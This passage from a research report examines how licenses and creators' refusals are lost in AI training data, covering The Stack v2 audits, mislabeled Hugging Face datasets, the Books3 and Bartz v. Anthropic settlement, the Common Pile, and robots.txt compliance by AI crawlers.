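| None | Restrictive | 1,868,500 | 193,358 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1,024,095 | 92,633 |
| Total | | 60,871,173 | 6,084,285 |

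The two restrictive rows give the number of restricted files:

1,868,500 + 1,024,095 = 2,892,595

2,892,595 / 582,933,549 ≈ 0.5 percent

For the smaller set, the same sum gives 285,991 files out of 87,175,702, or 0.33 percent. The difference should not be attributed to the extra filtering, because the smaller set should be a subset of the full one, but Jahanshahi and Mockus report an overlap of only 26 percent.

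It is also unclear how much of The Stack v2 the "full" set covers. Jahanshahi and Mockus examined 583 million files, but they quote BigCode's figure of more than 3 billion for the corpus, about five times as many. Their count is much closer to the 528 million files, in 32 languages, that Lozhkov and colleagues used for their largest model. Jahanshahi and Mockus may have audited the full training set, which matters most for models, rather than everything BigCode released.

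About two thirds of the 2.9 million restricted files (1.87 million) entered the corpus as unlicensed. If BigCode had required a permissive license, as it did for version 1, it would have excluded those files and left about 1.02 million. The restricted share might not have fallen much, though, because the stricter rule would also have removed many other files.

The result depends even more on how one treats files without a license. In another 36.9 million cases, the first known project had no license, and the corpus recorded the file as either permissive or unlicensed. These cases make up 6.3 percent of the full set, not counting unlicensed files that appear in only one project. They may not matter if a developer promises to exclude copyleft code, but they are a much bigger problem than the 2.9 million if the developer promises to use only code whose authors gave permission.

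Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that a file carries the license of the project where it first appeared. They acknowledge that some files have their own license, so the count has the same weakness as the duplicates in the earlier audit. When a GPL project contains the earliest public copy of an MIT file, the audit counts that file as restricted. This could happen if the file's author published it on a private website or as a download before putting it in a public repository. The audit also takes project licenses from World of Code's license map, which relies on automatic detection that makes mistakes. Commit dates can be wrong too, since they normally come from the programmer's computer.

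Other features of the method make the count too low. The audit compared licenses only for files with a wrong origin, so it left out about 90 percent of the full set. If ScanCode missed the GPL in an original project and labeled its files as unlicensed, the corpus would contain them with the correct origin, and the audit would not count them. The audit would also miss edited copies. If the programmer changed a line of the C file, the result would be a new file that first appeared in her MIT repository, and World of Code would correctly report that repository as its origin.

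Neither audit included a manual check of what share of the flagged files were actually under a restrictive license. A reviewer could estimate that share with fairly little work by reading the histories of a few hundred of the 2.9 million files. Until someone does, the count is best read as a rough sign that The Stack v2 contains millions of restricted files.

### Edited copies in Java

A later study, Popescu's *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code* (2025), gives some idea of how many edited copies such audits miss. Popescu wanted Java code absent from The Stack v2, so that researchers could fairly test models trained on that dataset. He collected 7.8 million Java files from about 10,000 GPL and AGPL repositories, removed automatically generated files and internal duplicates, and searched for the remaining 3.03 million or so in the Java part of The Stack v2.

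About 900,000 files had an identical copy there, and another 800,000 had a near-copy. To find near-copies, Popescu ignored capitalization and spacing, split each file into overlapping seven-character sequences, and estimated what share of the sequences two files had in common. He counted them as near-copies if the share was above 0.7. Excluding both groups left 1.33 million files for the test set, which he called StackLessV2.

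Fifty-six percent of the distinct copyleft files from the GPL and AGPL projects had an exact or near copy in a corpus that was supposed to exclude copyleft code. The overlap is a far smaller share of the corpus, because even the near-deduplicated version of The Stack v2 has 154 million Java files. Popescu did not check which copy came first, so many of the matches may be permissive code that the GPL projects had borrowed.

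Nearly half of the study's matches were near-copies, which an exact comparison of hashes would have missed. If the same ratio held for the restricted files that Jahanshahi and Mockus traced, the true count would be nearly twice theirs. But Java may not be typical, and Popescu chose settings that find more near-copies but also produce some false matches. Java classes also tend to follow common templates, so two programmers can write similar files independently.

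### What the corpus builders have changed

BigCode has made one documented correction to its license rules. Version 1.1 of The Stack dropped the weak copyleft licenses that the first release had accepted. Files under those licenses made up less than 0.5 percent of the Python data. The correction was easy because BigCode only had to change its list of accepted licenses and filter the files again. Changing the list does not fix a wrongly copied file, because that file's license label is wrong.

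*The Stack* asks users to report misclassified files, but someone has to notice each one first. BigCode also removes the repositories of developers who opt out, which helps only if the developer finds the copy.

The Stack v3, which Hugging Face released in 2026, handles licenses the same way as version 2, but with newer software. It covers 224 million repositories as they stood in August 2025. ScanCode still reads only files whose names suggest a license or a readme, so it would miss a GPL notice at the top of an ordinary source file. Katzy and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a text search could find millions of such notices. The corpus also still admits files with no license, and its documentation mentions neither audit.

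Two other changes affect copied files. Hugging Face downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a like), which removes many whole-project copies but not single files that someone pasted into a new project. The training version also keeps only one file from each group of near-copies, chosen by the repository's number of stars, then its number of forks, then whether it has a permissive license, and finally its age. As a result, a copy in a popular project will usually be kept over the original in an obscure one. Age is the only criterion related to which file came first, and it is an imperfect guide because an old repository can contain a recently copied file.

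The new corpus labels files that appear to be third-party code, such as a library that developers have copied into their own project. Users could drop these files or scan them individually, since they are the most likely to have their own license. No comparable audit of version 3 seems to be public yet.

Other teams keep building on earlier versions of The Stack. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a text corpus meant to reduce legal risk, includes 26.6 billion tokens from The Stack v1. Its builders describe BigCode's license filter as a heuristic that can't guarantee each file's terms, but they decided that a strong open code model would be nearly impossible to train without the data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on The Stack v2 and notes that users must comply with the original licenses themselves. If a file is mislabeled, users would first have to find its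 original license.

Kandpal and colleagues used a stricter rule for the *Stack V2* portion of Common Pile, their openly licensed corpus. They kept only code from repositories with a detected open license, and if a repository had several licenses, all of them had to be on the Blue Oak Council's list. This left 218 million documents. The rule would exclude the 1.87 million restricted files that entered The Stack v2 as unlicensed. But Kandpal and colleagues relied on BigCode's license detection, so most of the 1.02 million restricted files that BigCode had labeled as permissive could still pass.

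## Can the license on a dataset be trusted, and do verified sources help?

License terms get lost in datasets much as they do in source files. One team collects text from the web, another selects and annotates some of it, and a third combines hundreds of such datasets. Each may upload the result to a hosting site under a single license, which may not cover the text inside. For example, the creators of SQuAD, a dataset for testing reading comprehension, paid workers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles. Their license can cover the questions but not the paragraphs.

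The license listed for a dataset on a hosting site is a poor guide to its actual terms. In an audit of 1,858 datasets, only 38 percent of the Hugging Face labels that allowed commercial use matched the terms annotators traced to the datasets' creators. A corpus builder can avoid the worst errors by taking text only from sources where the rights holder chose the license, but this leaves much less text to train on.

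### Books3 and the Anthropic settlement

Books3 is a collection of 196,640 plain-text books taken from a pirate library called Bibliotik. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection circulated under the MIT license, although the books' owners had given no permission. This is license laundering on a large scale. Developers who trained models on Books3, including Meta with LLaMA, then released those models under their own licenses, which did not disclose the use of pirated books. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright owners, forced the withdrawal of Books3.

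A cofounder of Anthropic had downloaded the collection in early 2021. The MIT label almost certainly did not mislead him, since the court found in its fair-use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* that he knew the books were pirated. The company later downloaded at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen and two million from another, PiLiMi. Three writers sued Anthropic in August 2024.

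In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use. But according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), he did not extend fair use to the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded for a "central library." Anthropic was liable for those copies whether or not it had trained on them, and buying a book later did not undo the infringement. Liability depended on how the company had obtained each file, which a license label does not record.

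Poor records kept the owners of the Books3 titles from suing Anthropic as a group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) compared the information available for identifying books in each pirate library. LibGen had a catalog with the title, author, publisher, ISBN (the standard number for a published edition) and hash of each file, although Anthropic's expert pointed to a list of reported errors that had grown by about one entry for every 400 books. Books3 had only filenames. Some gave a title and an author, which can fit several editions with separate copyrights. Others were private notes, such as "math" for a book called *Mathematics, Substance and Surmise*. Another 1,284 files were empty, and about 3,750 contained only part of a book.

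The writers' expert proposed identifying books from their text. A program splits a known book into sentences, drops those under ten words, hashes each of the rest, and looks for the same hashes in an unidentified file. If the matches cluster in one place, the file may be a different book that quotes the first, but if they occur throughout, it is probably a copy. Because the program needs the known book's text, it can check whether a given book is in a collection but can't identify a file when nobody knows which book to compare it with. The judge certified a class for LibGen and PiLiMi and refused one for Books3.

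Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 listed works, at about $3,000 each before fees and costs. The list is far shorter than the seven million downloads, partly because the libraries held duplicates and partly because a book needed an ISBN or Amazon number and a timely US copyright registration to qualify. A title in Books3 is covered only if it is also on this list. Many popular ones probably are, since Anthropic's expert looked for 82 popular titles and found at least 65 of them in each of the three libraries. None of the settlement money was for the Books3 copies themselves, although Jewitt and colleagues present the settlement as the cost of laundering Books3.

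### How often hosting sites have the wrong license

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the licenses of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 widely used collections. Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, for example to make a model follow instructions. Licenses may matter more for these datasets than for scraped web pages, because the creators of a fine-tuning dataset made it to train models, while the author of a news article wrote it for readers. Mahari and colleagues therefore expect that fair use is less likely to excuse someone who ignores the license.

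For each dataset, annotators followed the same steps:

1. Collect every license reported for the dataset on GitHub, on Hugging Face, on Papers with Code (a site that linked research papers to code and data), in the research paper, and in the collection itself.
2. Look for a license that the creators gave to the data and not just to the accompanying code. A Hugging Face label counted only if the creators had uploaded it themselves.
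3. Record the type of license, or "unspecified" if the creators gave none.
4. Classify the license by whether it allows commercial use, only non-commercial use, or only academic use. If a dataset had several licenses, the strictest one decided.

The annotators found that 856 datasets allowed commercial use, 352 allowed only non-commercial use and 80 allowed only academic use. They found no license for the other 570.

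The hosting sites had far more gaps. The license was missing for 72 percent of the datasets on GitHub, 69 percent on Hugging Face and 70 percent on Papers with Code. The sites' license category differed from the annotators' for 57, 65 and 46 percent of the datasets, respectively, and Mahari and colleagues report that the sites' labels were too permissive for 29, 27 and 16 percent. All of these rates are shares of the full 1,858 datasets. A missing license counts as a mismatch if the annotators found one, and as "too permissive" if the dataset was restricted, although a cautious builder would leave out a dataset with no listed license.

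Someone working from an approved list needs to know how often a label that allows commercial use is right. The counts that Mahari and colleagues published give the answer for each site:

| Site | Labels allowing commercial use | Creators allow it | No license found for the data | Creators restrict it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub | 519 | 349 (67%) | 112 (22%) | 58 (11%) |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 (38%) | 164 (35%) | 122 (26%) |
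| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 (89%) | 31 (9%) | 7 (2%) |

The same counts show how much depends on the treatment of missing labels. Of the 432 datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face labeled 122 as open to commercial use and 93 as restricted, and had no license for the other 217. Admitting only datasets labeled as open to commercial use would have kept out 72 percent of the restricted ones, while excluding only datasets labeled as restricted would have kept out 22 percent. On GitHub, the second approach would have kept out none, because GitHub labeled none of the 1,858 datasets as restricted.

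Mahari and colleagues think many wrong labels arise because contributors mistake the license on code for a license on data. A GitHub repository often contains both a dataset and the code that produced it.

The percentages are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Five collections supplied 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets. One of them, CommitPackFT, accounts for 277, apparently one per programming language, and these probably share a license. If a site mislabeled that collection, its error rate would rise by up to 15 percentage points. The audit also kept datasets that appear in more than one collection.

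OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, made up 12.3 percent of the licenses the annotators recorded. Mahari and colleagues counted these terms as a non-commercial license for simplicity, but noted that they are a contract and may not bind people who only download the data. If someone used OpenAI's models to write a dataset and released it under Apache-2.0, the audit could count the Apache label as too permissive. Some of the 122 restricted datasets in the Hugging Face row may be of this kind.

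In another respect the audit was lenient, because annotators accepted the license that a dataset's creators had chosen without checking whether the creators owned the text. If the compiler of Books3 had chosen the MIT license, the annotators would have recorded it as correct. The audit therefore measures how often a license goes missing or changes after the creators choose it, but it can't detect a license that the creators had no right to grant.

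Labels may have improved since 2023, but many are still missing. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which 74.7 percent of the datasets on Hugging Face had no recognizable license tag. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) that more than half of the license fields for language models were also empty. They trained a classifier to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file. These predictions may help researchers map the ecosystem, but they are not evidence that a rights holder gave permission.

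### Labels without license texts

A correctly labeled item may still lack the documents its license requires. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt's team examined items labeled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. They ran ScanCode, the license scanner described earlier, on files whose names suggested a license, notice or readme. An item passed if these files contained at least 90 percent of the license text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

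| Item | Number examined | Has license text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face datasets | 1,015 | 36 | 30 | 23 (2.3%) |
| Hugging Face models | 4,077 | 171 | 197 | 132 (3.2%) |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 15,081 | 12,537 | 12,172 (74.2%) |

The filename search may have missed a few texts, but it found 93.6 percent of what it should have in a check against full scans. The misses are therefore far too few to explain the gap between the two sites.

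This is probably because programmers on GitHub are used to putting a LICENSE file at the top of a repository, while uploaders on Hugging Face usually enter the license's name in the dataset card and add no file. Large organizations do the same. Among the 15 most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face, only 7 of 462 items had both documents.

A creator who enters "MIT" on a dataset card almost certainly wants to let others reuse the data, so these findings don't mean that 97.7 percent of the labels are false. Jewitt's team argues that reuse without the license text and notice may fall outside the license, which would leave the work under ordinary copyright. That is a legal risk for people who redistribute the data, but not evidence that the creator objected.

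Missing copyright notices are a bigger problem for a corpus builder. The notice names the person who claims to own the work, and without it the builder may have nobody to ask whether the license is genuine. Users who want to comply can't preserve a missing notice, and most notices that do exist are dropped downstream. Jewitt's team followed 58 links from fully documented datasets to models trained on them and found the dataset's notice preserved in 16. Of 2,104 links from fully documented models to applications, 121 kept the model's notice.

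### What happens to the terms downstream

In *Don't Trust the Label*, published in July 2026, Jewitt and colleagues traced license labels from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to the GitHub applications that used those models. They found 232,270 of these paths, which they call chains, linking 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so programs can compare their meaning. It has an Apache-2.0 label, and 1,656 applications use it. Its developers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared license and three require derived works to keep the same terms.

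In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one item had no declared license. That figure overstates how often a label hides unlicensed data, because the unlicensed item can be anywhere in the chain, including the application at the end. In 91,067 chains, or 39 percent, an item with a license depended on an item without one, which is closer to what people mean by laundering.

These percentages also weight popular datasets heavily, because a dataset behind a widely used model can be part of thousands of chains. Ten percent of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a licensed model depended on an unlicensed dataset. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labeled photographs, reached 1,709 applications by itself. Settling the terms of a few dozen datasets would therefore change the results a lot, whereas mislabeled source files number in the millions and have no similarly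 quick fix.

Jewitt and colleagues then checked whether the original terms survived in the 87,639 chains in which every item had a license. When the dataset had a permissive license, the application did too in 95.1 percent of cases. Every type of license that imposes stronger obligations survived in less than 7 percent of cases. Share-alike licenses, such as the Creative Commons license that requires adaptations to keep the same terms, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7 percent. The terms on the Wikipedia dataset survived in full in 86 of 4,849 chains. Most of the lost terms were replaced by a permissive license.

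A low survival rate does not necessarily mean many violations, because it is still disputed whether a model counts as derived from its training data. If it doesn't, a developer who trains a model on Wikipedia may be free to release that model under Apache-2.0.

Application developers often choose a permissive license anyway, so their label would frequently match the dataset's even if they had never looked at it. The high survival rate of permissive labels is therefore not evidence of care, either. The February results fit this explanation, since so few applications preserved the actual notices. Most developers seem to choose a license for their own work with little regard for what it was built from, so you can infer almost nothing about the terms of the underlying data from the license on a model or application.

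The two papers share another limitation. Jewitt's team could follow only models whose developers declared their training data, which were 136,890 of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, or 7.1 percent. Those developers may be more or less careful about licenses than others, so the bias could go either way. The chains also run from datasets to models and applications, never from one dataset to another, so the studies do not measure how often terms disappear when someone repackages a dataset, the step that matters most for a pretraining corpus.

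### Choosing sources instead of trusting labels

If labels are unreliable, a builder can ignore them unless they come from the rights holder. Kandpal and colleagues did this for the Common Pile, a corpus of about eight terabytes from 30 sources, accepting a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the license information. They accepted works in the public domain and works under licenses that allow anyone to use, modify and share them for any purpose. They left out text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open license on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

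The rule led them to reject some convenient sources. They left out OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, which is known to have inaccurate license information. They also rejected YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts, and a dataset of posts from the discussion site Hacker News.

To replace the YouTube transcripts, they picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material under an open license, then transcribed 1.1 million videos. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons markers. They expected many false matches, so they manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those where everything was under a Creative Commons license. They used the Data Provenance Initiative's records to find fine-tuning datasets whose creators owned the content.

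A small team can check the ownership of 1,000 websites or 2,000 channels, but nobody can check it for hundreds of millions of documents. The rule would also have kept out Books3, whatever its label, because the people who distributed it clearly did not own the books. But it also excludes openly licensed pages on sites that mix them with other material.

Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge several ways in which restricted text could still get in:

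- Someone may have laundered a work so well that the source looks genuine.
- Copyright owners may have changed their licenses since the team collected the data in late 2024.
- A public-domain document, such as a US government report, may quote a book that is still under copyright.

The code is a more serious exception because most of it comes from The Stack v2 and shares the wrongly recorded origins described in the previous section.

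Question-and-answer sites have a milder version of the same problem. The Common Pile includes posts from Stack Exchange, whose users agree to an open license when they post. A user who pastes in a page from a textbook has no right to license it, and checking the site as a whole would not reveal the copying.

Kandpal and colleagues do not estimate how much restricted text these gaps let through. A reviewer could sample documents from each source and look for earlier copies elsewhere, but that takes far more work than checking a license. Without a measured error rate, the case for verified sources rests for now on how the team chose them. That gives strong reason to expect verified sources to exclude whole collections of pirated work, but weaker reason to expect them to exclude a restricted passage or file inside an otherwise legitimate source.

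Common Corpus is almost the same size as the Common Pile and accepts similar licenses, but it includes text from OpenAlex and does not keep full license information for every document. A user who later learns that one kind of license is unsuitable therefore can't reliably remove the affected documents. The Open License Corpus is about a ninth of the size of the Common Pile and includes Hacker News conversations. KL3M's builders reject even share-alike licenses, so it consists almost entirely of government documents.

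### What models lose

Kandpal and colleagues first compared corpora by training identical models on 28 billion tokens from each. Every model had 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on the three other open corpora on every test. It also beat a model trained on the Pile, an older corpus that includes unlicensed text, on all but two tests.

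The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered corpus of ordinary web pages, scored highest on most tests. The Common Pile model beat it on two tests of academic knowledge but did clearly worse on three tests of everyday reasoning, including HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. Performance on HellaSwag depends heavily on training text about hobbies, sports and daily life. Personal blogs contain a lot of this text, but few bloggers openly license their work, so choosing sources by license also changes which subjects a model learns about.

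The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first learned from one trillion tokens. It beat older models of the same size and training length, such as the first LLaMA, on more than half of the tests and was especially good at programming. The second learned from two trillion tokens and performed about as well as Llama 2 and other models trained with the same amount of computation.

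These comparisons of data quality are fair, but the other models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers now train on much more text. Kandpal and colleagues included Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as a reference for then-current practice. It beat the two-trillion-token Comma model on most tests. To reach even two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and repetition on that scale probably adds little. The Common Pile therefore shows that openly licensed text can match unlicensed text when the amount of training is the same, but not that there is enough such text to train a leading model.

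Anthropic's records in the *Bartz* case give some idea of how useful unlicensed books are to a developer. According to the District Court, the company's models suffered a "performance hit" after it stopped training on the pirated copies, and it looked for replacements of at least the same quality. From 2024 it bought and scanned print books. The judge's fair-use ruling left the authors with little prospect of recovering damages for this. Buying a book gives the developer a lawful copy with a clear provenance, but it does not require the author's consent to training.

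## Can a creator's refusal be honored across copies and over time?

Creators can usually refuse to let developers train on a work only at a particular address, such as a web page or a GitHub repository. In a 2025 test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers stayed away from a site that barred them completely. But a refusal at one address does not cover copies elsewhere, and it comes too late for datasets and models that already include the work.

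### What each signal covers

The most common signal, robots.txt, lists the paths that each named crawler may or may not visit. Rules under an asterisk apply to every crawler that the file does not name. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1 percent of the files in its sample had only asterisk rules, which treat AI crawlers and search engines alike. An operator who wants search traffic but no training has to name the AI crawlers one by one and keep adding new ones.

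Robots.txt also has no field for the purpose of a visit. Google said in a recent video that the file governs crawling, not what anyone does with the content afterward (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*).

| Signal | Who sets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Site operator | Paths on one site, for the crawlers it addresses |
| Page or image tag | Whoever controls the page or server | One page or image at one address |
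| Terms of service | Site operator | Any use the terms describe |
| Opt-out registry | Creator or subject of the material | Entries in the datasets that use the registry |
| The Stack's request process | Repository owner | Repositories under one GitHub account |

Page tags are more precise than robots.txt, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) notes that few sites have adopted the newer tags meant for AI, such as NoAI. Terms of service can express almost any condition, such as allowing search engines but forbidding commercial training. Most crawlers ignore these terms, according to Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) in *Consent in Crisis*.

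Registries and request processes work on a dataset after someone has built it. Hugging Face has integrated a tool from Spawning AI that lets people search a dataset for their personal information and remove it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) objects that people must first know that a dataset contains their information. Similarly, a developer can look up her GitHub username in BigCode's process for The Stack, see which of her repositories the corpus contains, and ask BigCode to leave them out of the next release.

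### How much of the web refuses

Longpre and colleagues provide a baseline for how many sites refuse. They studied the sites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three text corpora made from Common Crawl. Their sample included the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, about 3,950 after overlaps, and a random 10,000 of the 10.1 million sites that appear in all three. They collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service for January 2016 to April 2024 from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive.

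They counted text as restricted by robots.txt if the site completely barred at least one of seven organizations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The table gives their estimates with 95 percent margins of error.

| Corpus | Dates of the crawls | Tokens restricted by robots.txt | Tokens restricted by terms of service |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| C4 | April 2019 | 5.0% (±1.5) | 43.2% (±15.2) |
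| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 | 6.6% (±2.3) | 52.8% (±30.3) |
| Dolma | May 2020 to June 2023 | 5.6% (±1.9) | 52.3% (±15.4) |

The share restricted by robots.txt was about 1 percent in mid-2023. It rose quickly after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that sites could use to refuse AI training. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3 percent of tokens to between 20 and 33 percent within a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45 percent. Most of these refusals therefore came after the crawls behind all three corpora had ended, and anyone who downloads C4 still gets the restricted text.

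Many sites refused some crawlers and overlooked others. Among the largest C4 sites, those that barred OpenAI held 25.9 percent of the tokens, those that barred Common Crawl held 13.3 percent, and those that barred Meta held 4.1 percent. So at least 12.6 percent of the tokens were on sites that refused OpenAI but let Common Crawl copy the same pages for anyone to download. In addition, 4.5 percent of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic does not recognize as its own, but did not bar its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

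The estimates for terms of service are much less certain, but even their lower bounds are far above the robots.txt figures. A crawler that obeyed only robots.txt would still collect most of the text whose terms restrict crawling or AI use.

Longpre and colleagues also report conflicts between the terms of service and robots.txt files of the largest C4 sites. By share of tokens, 35.1 percent had terms against crawling but no robots.txt file, and 20.3 percent had a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms. These figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that nearly all of these sites had both documents by 2024, so the categories probably include sites that had both but put a restriction in only one. Some conflicts are unavoidable because robots.txt can't express a ban on commercial use alone. An operator who wants such a ban has to either admit commercial crawlers or turn away academic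 ones too.

Refusals have probably become more common since 2024. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that follow the rules. Zyte sells web-scraping services. Its figure counts sites, so it is not directly comparable with shares of tokens.

### Whether crawlers obey

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled test so far, run on a busy site belonging to the researchers' university. They posted four versions of the site's robots.txt file for two weeks each. The first barred crawlers from only three paths. The second asked them to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third limited most of them to one folder, and the fourth barred most of them from the whole site. The last two versions exempted Googlebot and seven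 other crawlers.

The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that went to permitted pages. During the full ban, only the robots.txt file was permitted.

| Crawler | Use | Operator promised to obey | Limited to one folder | Barred from the site |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training data | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training data | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training data | No | 0% | 3% |
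| Amazonbot | AI search | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | AI search | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | AI search | No | 90% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Pages for chatbot users | Yes | 13% | 100% |

The results for the full ban agree with an earlier, smaller test that Kim and colleagues describe. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited the site in that test, six obeyed, as their operators had promised. Only Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, did not.

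GPTBot's low score in the one-folder test is harder to explain. It may have relied on an old copy of the file, or other bots may have used its name, a practice to which Kim and colleagues traced some apparent violations. The full ban came last, after most pages had been off limits for two weeks, so even a crawler that was slow to notice changes could pass that test. Applebot's score may also be misleading. When a file does not mention Applebot, it follows the rules for Googlebot, and the test file let Googlebot in.

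These results come from one site, and some crawlers visited rarely. ClaudeBot made only 684 visits across all 36 sites the team monitored for 40 days. The test also can't cover scrapers that hide what they are. Bots the team could identify made 42 percent of the visits, and the rest came from people and unidentified bots.

More recent evidence mostly concerns fetchers, which open a page because a chatbot's user has asked about it. In *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, Southern (2026) describes data showing that ChatGPT's fetcher reaches sites that have disallowed it. OpenAI now says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to such requests, although Kim's team had listed the same bot in 2025 as one that OpenAI promised would obey. In *Explaining robots.txt*, Rijo (2026) reports that 15 percent of AI fetchers in Europe ignored the file. A fetched page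 does not necessarily become training data, so these findings are not evidence that GPTBot or ClaudeBot has stopped obeying. But compliance is voluntary, and a company can narrow its promise at any time.

### One refusal, from the page to the model

Suppose a freelance writer published an essay in an online magazine in 2021 and decided in 2024 that she did not want models trained on it. The magazine controls the robots.txt file, so she has to persuade its editors to bar AI crawlers from the essay's address. They agree and bar every one they know of. GPTBot and ClaudeBot stop collecting the essay from that address.

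By then, several bloggers have reposted the essay on sites with their own robots.txt files. A crawler can obey every file it reads and still collect one of these copies.

Hong and colleagues found that copies of this kind are common in DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They confirmed that 168 images in their sample were résumés of real people, including 54 from bing.net, which serves images for Microsoft's search engine, and 53 from Pinterest's image server. The job seekers probably had not put them there. The team also traced a document showing a US Social Security number to a social media account in the holder's name. CommonPool linked to a copy on another site, so deleting the original post would not have broken the link.

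The writer's refusal also came after the crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but it visited the magazine in 2021, when the file had no rules about AI. CommonPool has the same problem, since its builders used crawls from 2014 to 2022. Before training, a developer can partly fix this by checking the current robots.txt file of every site in an old crawl and dropping pages the file now disallows. That would remove the magazine's page but not the reposts.

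Older versions of a dataset remain in circulation too. People who download The Stack agree to switch to the newest version when BigCode removes something, but BigCode can't see whether they do. A removal also doesn't change corpora that other teams have already built from an earlier release.

CommonPool handles deletions better in one respect, because it is a list of links and each user has to download the images again. When Hong and colleagues tried to download the images from a random sample of 12.8 million links in April 2025, 21.4 percent failed. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in another fifth the site refused access. However, the list still contained the captions, and people had already downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

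The download program obeyed tags on individual images, which stopped about 51,000 downloads in the sample, but it ignored robots.txt. An operator who had barred crawlers from a whole site would have needed to tag every image as well.

Removing the essay from the dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on it. The developer can leave the essay out of the next model's training data, but the old model may stay in use for years, and the writer has no easy way to learn whether it was trained on her essay.

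The programmer who asked BigCode to remove her short Python script has a similar problem. BigCode drops her repositories, but the script can stay in the corpus if someone else's repository contains a lawful copy. That copy is listed under the other person's account, so she won't find it by searching for her own username.

### What automatic removal missed in CommonPool

Besides accepting individual requests, CommonPool's builders ran a face detector over the collection so that the download program could blur faces by default. Users can turn the blurring off. In the builders' own comparison, the detector found 90.5 percent of faces and Amazon's commercial program Rekognition found 93.8 percent.

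Hong and colleagues checked the result by running Rekognition on 100,000 random images from their sample. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition reported a face and the builders' detector had found none. The team looked at all 1,445 and found that 854 showed real human faces, 357 showed drawings and 234 were false alarms. They then extrapolated to the whole collection:

854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

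Allowing for sampling error, the estimate is 100 to 119 million. It leaves out faces that both programs missed, and about 1,500 further images in which the builders' detector seems to have caught some faces but not others. But it applies to the full list of links, including dead ones. If the team drew its 100,000 images only from working links, someone downloading the collection in 2025 would have received about a fifth fewer than estimated.

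The detector was fairly accurate. Both programs found faces in roughly 17,500 of the 100,000 images, so the detector missed about one in 20 of the images in which Rekognition correctly found a face. It missed many images in total because the collection is so large.

Most of the missed faces were tiny, covering less than 400 square pixels, and would be hard to recognize. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a child. The people in these pictures could ask for removal only if they learned they were in the collection.

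### The EU's opt-out and an unfinished standard

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Reservations for online material should take a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. Rights holders cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research by universities and similar institutions. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

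Most of the largest American and European developers have also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the act. They commit to following the machine-readable preferences that sites express, as Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. This commitment helps less with refusals that appear only in terms of service, which are far more common than refusals in robots.txt. The directive also lets the rights holder choose, but a crawler usually detects only the site operator's choice.

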